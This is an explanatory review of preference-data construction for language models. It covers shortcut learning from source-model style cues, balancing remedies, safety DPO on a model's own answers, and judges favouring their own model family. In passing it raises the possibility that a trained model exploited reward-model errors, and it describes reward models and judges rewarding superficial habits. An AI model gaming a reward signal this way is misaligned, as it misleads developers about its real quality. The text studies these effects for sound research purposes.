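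Lee and colleagues trained a student model on pairs of solutions from a single model, in which the preferred and rejected solutions could each be right or wrong. All four combinations raised the student's mathematics score, from about 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one right. The student can hardly have improved by inferring that wrong answers are better. It may have learned from other differences in the reasoning, or the training may have helped regardless of which solution was preferred.

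Kim, Bai and colleagues analyse a case in which quality affects only optimisation. Their policy predicts a number with some random noise, and its reward falls with the squared distance from the target. The verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, so any source that can produce every answer leads to the same best policy. One answer in each pair is the best of $K$ samples. With a very large $K$, the curvature of the loss is

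$$\frac{\delta^2+1}{2}$$

times what it would be with ordinary samples, where $\delta$ is the policy's average error in standard deviations of its noise. Higher curvature generally makes optimisation easier. It is five times as high when $\delta=3$ but only half as high when $\delta=0$, so better samples help most when the policy is still far from the target.

In a test with language models, they trained the same Tülu model on UltraFeedback. In each round, the current model wrote 16 new answers to each prompt, and a reward model replaced the preferred answer if one of them scored higher. For comparison, they kept the original data and updated only the reference policy. The model with improved data won 52.4 per cent of comparisons after one round and 54.1 per cent after two. Better answers therefore gave a small advantage over updating the reference policy alone.

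The same reward model selected the training answers and judged the comparisons, which favours the improved data. The two-round model won 58.6 per cent of comparisons against a model trained once on the original data, but scored lower than that model on all four other benchmarks. It scored 68.6 per cent on a test of following precise instructions, down from 76.2 per cent for the model trained once. Kim, Bai and colleagues see no consistent sign that the model exploited errors in the reward model, but the lower scores leave that possibility open.

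A more direct test would rank the same held-out pairs by each trained policy's implied reward, then repeat the training with more data and more steps. If the difference between two sources disappeared, it would have come from optimisation or too little data, but if it remained, the sources would have taught the model different preferences.

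## When the source model gives away which answer is preferred

In the cheapest recipe that Geng and colleagues tested, the larger of two models always supplies the preferred answer. A learner that can tell the two models' answers apart can fit every label without assessing their quality. The fitted score reflects whatever distinguishes the models, including both real differences in quality and habits such as putting key phrases in bold. Training tends to pick up the differences that are easiest to detect, which are often habits.

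Language models are easy to tell apart by their writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which model had written a text, and it was highly accurate even when the prompts controlled the length and format of the answers. Shuffling the words in each text hardly reduced its accuracy, so word choice alone reveals a lot about which model wrote the text.

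### How well one habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how often a single feature of style identifies the preferred answer. If one model writes all the preferred answers, another writes all the rejected ones, and they write independently, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big|p_c-p_r\big|$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of the two models' answers that have the feature.

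Suppose the preferred answer always comes from one model and the rejected answer from another, and that 80 per cent of the first model's answers contain bold type, compared with 30 per cent of the second's. In 56 per cent of pairs, only the preferred answer has bold type, and in 6 per cent only the rejected one does. In the other 38 per cent, both do or neither does, so a guess is right half the time. Choosing the answer with bold type, and guessing when that doesn't settle it, therefore predicts $56+19=75$ per cent of the labels. A larger dataset does not change this, because the 80 and 30 per cent are properties of the two models.

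A reward model that scored only bold type would lower its log-loss on these pairs from 0.69 to 0.46 without learning anything about quality. If it could use five independent habits with the same frequencies, it would identify the preferred answer 95 per cent of the time.

An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. If the first model uses bold type in 80 per cent of its mathematics answers and 30 per cent of its programming answers, and the second does the reverse, bold type predicts nothing overall. But it still predicts 75 per cent of the labels within each subject, and a language model can easily classify prompts by subject.

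The link weakens if each model sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Suppose a judge prefers the first model's answer in 70 per cent of pairs, regardless of bold type. With the original frequencies, bold type then appears in 65 per cent of preferred answers and 45 per cent of rejected ones, and predicts only 60 per cent of the labels. But mixing models cannot remove every such link. If better models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label in any fair comparison.

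### Single pairs against a judged pool

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model. Many models had written the original answers, and a language model had judged them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of two models from one family, and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. They repeated this with five pairs of models.

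They also built a dataset from the answers of nine models, without using a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always labeled the answer from the higher tier as preferred. The table shows the change in each student's average benchmark score, in percentage points. The average covers four benchmarks in the first row and seven in the others.

| Student | Judged pool | Single pairs, average of five | Nine models, no judge |
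|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

For the four students with complete results, the nine-model data closed a little over a quarter of the average gap between single pairs and the judged pool. The two source models still determine every label in these data, so a learner that recognised all nine models and their tiers could fit every pair. But this shortcut is harder to learn because no single feature marks the preferred answer in every pair.

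The judged pool and the single pairs differ both in which models wrote the answers and in how the answers were ranked, so comparing them cannot show how much of the 4.8 points comes from variety and how much from the judge. Curci and colleagues also searched different ranges of learning rates for the two kinds of data, because high rates badly damaged students trained on single pairs.

Their measurements of style do show that shortcuts were available. In the pairs from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families, the preferred answer was longer 81 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in the judged data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such bias. For one of those model pairs, the team trained a classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bullet points and boxed results, of answers to GSM8K problems. It would score a randomly chosen preferred answer above a randomly chosen rejected one 83 per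 cent of the time. For another model pair, which the team chose as an extreme case, the figure was 100 per cent.

The policies' implied rewards also ordered the training pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often with single pairs than with the judged pool, although the students improved less. A shortcut would produce this pattern. But a judge's verdicts on two similar answers are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule, so some of the difference would exist without any shortcut.

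Results from single pairs of models complicate the case for variety. Training on data that preferred OLMo 2 32B's answers to OLMo 2 1B's improved the last four students in the table by 0.95 points on average, nearly as much as the 1.01 points from nine models. The preferred answer was longer only 44 per cent of the time in that dataset, so the lack of a length cue may have helped as much as variety would have.

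The same pair of models lowered the OLMo student's score by 0.44 points. The rejected answers came from a more fully trained version of that student, which solved 67 per cent of GSM8K problems compared with the student's 52 per cent. The student may have learned to avoid answers better than its own, which would explain the drop without a shortcut.

### The same answers with different labels

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal) changed the labels while keeping the answers fixed. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered about 60,000 prompts. In one dataset, Gemma's answer was always labelled as preferred. In another, a reward model chose the preferred answer, and picked Gemma's about 70 per cent of the time. Three further datasets paired the best and worst of five samples from a single model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval for two students.

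| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Gemma always preferred to Mistral | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| Same answers, reward model chooses | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Both answers from Gemma | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Both answers from Mistral | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Both answers from the student | 22.4% | 22.8% |

Using the reward model to pick the preferred answer, instead of always preferring Gemma's, nearly doubled the smaller student's win rate. On Arena-Hard, however, that student did slightly better when Gemma's answers were always preferred, with 14.9 per cent against 13.6. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and students trained to prefer Gemma's answers picked up habits like this.

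Relabelling weakened the link between source and label, but it also corrected the roughly 30 per cent of pairs in which the reward model scored Mistral's answer higher. Either change could explain the improvement. The same-source datasets also had the advantage of a clearer contrast within each pair, because choosing from five samples separates the answers more than taking one from each model.

Labelling by source does not always do harm. When Geng and colleagues relabelled their data with GPT-4o, results did not improve. They suspect that GPT-4o's bias toward long answers was partly to blame, because the student trained on its labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. Their source-based labels also matched the judge's more often than Huang and Goyal's did, so there was less to correct.

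### Safety training on a model's own answers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about variety in *More is Less*. They used DPO to train six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Each dataset used the same 10,000 prompts, but the answers came from different sources.

The table gives the attack success rate, the share of 100 harmful test requests that drew a fully harmful response according to GPT-4o. A lower rate is safer. "Dataset answer" means the answer people preferred in the original PKU-SafeRLHF data.

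| Source of the answers | Who chose the preferred one | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset answer and student | Always the dataset answer | 57% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o and student | Always GPT-4o | 54% | 30–66% |
| Larger model and student | Always the larger model | 55% | 33–69% |
| Pool of six similar models | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Pool of eleven models | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
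| Original dataset pairs | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| Student only | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

Training on the student's own answers gave the lowest rate for every model. When the team repeated the experiment with ordinary prompts, each student's average score on general benchmarks differed by only about two points across the datasets. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge through multiple-choice questions, so they are a poor measure of how a model writes. The averages also hid some changes on individual tests. One Mistral model scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when trained with GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones, compared with 47 per cent when trained on the original data, but the version trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers scored 11 points higher on a test of common misconceptions.

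A second safety measure gives a different ranking. It counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. By this measure, the attack success rate averaged 36 per cent with the pool of eleven models and 54 per cent with the student's own answers. A model can refuse without using these phrases, so GPT-4o's grades are probably more reliable. Still, the advantage of self-generated answers over a judged pool is less certain than the advantage of both over pairs labelled by source.

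Wang and colleagues looked for a shortcut by training a linear classifier to separate preferred from rejected answers. When GPT-4o wrote all the preferred answers and the student wrote all the rejected ones, the classifier separated them almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few training steps. When the student wrote both, the classifier's scores for preferred and rejected answers overlapped, and the loss fell slowly.

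Across all the students and datasets, the safest results came at moderate separability. Wang and colleagues suggest that very easy pairs let a student learn superficial cues, while very hard ones contain too little information about safety. The finding is a correlation, and separability is an ambiguous measure because a classifier could also easily separate refusals from harmful answers, which is a difference the student should learn.

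The team then removed three possible cues from the pairs that preferred the dataset answer. The student's attack success rate was originally 51 per cent. It was 49 per cent after they matched the average lengths, 60 per cent after they removed formatting marks, and 53 per cent after they kept only pairs with equally relevant answers. None of these cues explains the failure by itself. The student may use many small cues at once, or the cause may be something else.

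Another possible cause is wrong labels. All the students had already received some safety training, so some of their answers to harmful prompts were presumably proper refusals. A rule that always rejects the student's answer trains the student to avoid those refusals too, whereas a reward model comparing two of the student's answers can score the refusal higher.

### When variety helps

The two sets of results are compatible if what matters is how well an answer's source predicts its label. When a stronger model is added and its answers always win, the source predicts every label. In Huang and Goyal's judged data, it predicts about 70 per cent of them. When both answers come from one model, the source can't predict which is preferred. Using a variety of source models therefore helps when a judge labels the answers and each model wins some comparisons and loses others.

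A single source removes only this shortcut. If the reward model that picks the winner likes long answers, length will still predict the label.

The evidence fits this account but does not establish it. In all three projects, the datasets with the strongest link between source and label also had labels assigned without regard to the content of the answers. The gain from using nine models without judging their answers shows that variety can help somewhat even when the source still determines every label. None of the teams varied that link while holding answer quality and label accuracy constant.

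Data like Huang and Goyal's would allow such a test. One could train one student only on pairs that Gemma won according to the reward model, and another on the same number of pairs with the wins split evenly between Gemma and Mistral. The labels would be equally reliable, and one could match the reward gaps. If the second student did better, the shortcut would be the likely reason.

### Checking for the shortcut

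A developer who has recorded each answer's source can measure how well the source predicts which answer is preferred. Li, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *IsoVRBench* for three public benchmarks in which people compare computer-generated videos. For each pair, they predicted that people would prefer the video whose generator more often beat the other in the rest of the data, using no information from the videos themselves.

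| Benchmark | Prediction from the two generators' names | VideoReward, a trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| GenAI-Bench | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| VBench-2.0 | 78.2% | 50.6% |

The high figures mean that a reward model can score well on these benchmarks by recognising the generator. People may still have judged fairly, since some generators are better than others.

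Comparing VideoReward's scores with people's preferences can test whether it learned to rely on which generator made a video. On VBench-2.0, people preferred CogVideo's videos in 28 per cent of its comparisons, while VideoReward scored them higher in 41 per cent, close to the 45 per cent that CogVideo had won in VideoReward's training data. VideoReward overrated both generators it had seen in training and underrated the two it had not. With only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

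*CHARM* (2025) applies a similar check to language. It compares the average score that a reward model gives each chatbot's answers with the chatbot's rating from human votes on Chatbot Arena. All the overrated chatbots had gone through preference training, which may have given them the habits that reward models score highly.

Evaluators can also use source names to split the test pairs into those the stronger model won, those the weaker model won, and those where both responses came from the same model. Suppose the stronger model wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with the weaker one. A reward model that scores responses only by their source will be right on 70 per cent of those comparisons, but on none of the ones the weaker model won. On same-source pairs it will do no better than chance. A reward model that scores responses by their content should do reasonably well on all three groups.

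### Breaking the link

*Balanced pairing* makes each source win as often as it loses against every other source. If one model has 700 wins and the other has 300, a developer could discard 400 of the first model's wins, leaving 600 pairs. Weighting the first model's wins by 0.71 and the second's by 1.67 instead keeps all the data and gives an effective sample of about 840 pairs. The wins also have to balance within each subject, because one model may win more often in mathematics and the other in programming.

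Balancing also hides some real differences in quality. In this example, it lowers the first model's log-odds of winning by 0.85 on every pair, so a pair that judges would split 70 to 30 in the first model's favor becomes even. If the first model wins mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, the reward model will undervalue accuracy. Balancing is impossible when the source determines the label, because the weaker model has no wins to keep.

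Taking both answers from the same source avoids these problems, and the source can vary from one prompt to the next. Li, He and colleagues built most of their video training pairs this way, by changing one property of a video, such as the order of its frames. When they left out the pairs whose two videos came from different generators, their reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.9 points on three benchmarks with human labels.

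Another remedy adds tied pairs, whose answers are equally good but differ in style. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, let each answer in a tie win equally often. If the policy's implied rewards for the two answers differ by $m$, the loss on the tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. A policy that prefers one style by 2 points has a loss of 1.13 on the tie, compared with 0.69 for an indifferent policy, so training pushes it towards indifference.

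Training on a tie has no effect if the policy already assigns both answers the same implied reward. Moya and colleagues therefore propose keeping the ties with the largest difference in implied reward. In their tests, this reduced the reliance on style about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. The method requires changing an answer's style without changing its content. This is difficult for source shortcuts because source models have many habits, and a model that rewrites an answer may add its own.

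### Judges that favour their relatives

In the cases so far, the source model predicted the label because of how developers built the pairs. If the judge is a language model, the source can also affect the verdict. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies judges related to the model that wrote a student model's training data, and defines preference leakage as the resulting inflation of the student's scores.

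*Preference Leakage* trained student models to imitate 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. Its leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students, relative to how both judges rate them. If a student wins 60 per cent of comparisons according to the judge it learned from and 40 per cent according to the other, the average is 50 per cent, and the first judge's win rate is 20 per cent above it. The score is the mean of this percentage difference for the two judges' students.

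For a Mistral student, leakage was 23.6 per cent between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4 per cent between Llama and Gemini, but about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. When the judges were different models from the same series as those that generated the data, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell to 8.9 per cent. It was 5.2 per cent when students learned from the two models' verdicts through DPO instead of imitating their answers. Imitating a judge's answers evidently passes on more of the judge's preferences than learning from its verdicts does.

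The judges did not seem to recognise their students, doing about as well as random guessing when asked directly. However, a small trained classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer in 82 per cent of cases. In a later test, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Concealing the models' names is therefore unlikely to help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, in tests on medical answers, revealing the names changed the size of judges' preference for their own answers by only about 8 per cent.

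Measuring such favouritism requires recording which model wrote each answer and which model judged it. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families judged answers from other models in all four. A Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 percentage points more than other answers, while a Yi judge showed no preference for Yi. These results partly reflect quality, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. Comparing different judges on the same answers removes this effect. Qwen answers got 62.0 per cent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent from the others, and Yi answers got 49.7 per cent from the Yi judge and 42.1 per cent from the others, so both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

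Much of this may be a preference for familiar text. Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to it, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated bias by 61 per cent. Other research is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes judges' preference for their own answers as real but small, variable and mostly a matter of style. It cites a test of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

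Even a modest bias in the judge can restore the link between source model and preferred answer that a judged pool is supposed to weaken. If two source models are equally good and the judge favours the one from its own family by 7 percentage points, that model will win about 57 per cent of the pairs. Importance weights cannot correct this bias. Using judges from several model families may partly cancel it out.

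Human labels can also help correct a judge. Li, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. The rates at which GPT-4 wrongly chose and wrongly rejected that answer differed by 17.8 percentage points. Changing the judge's instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.
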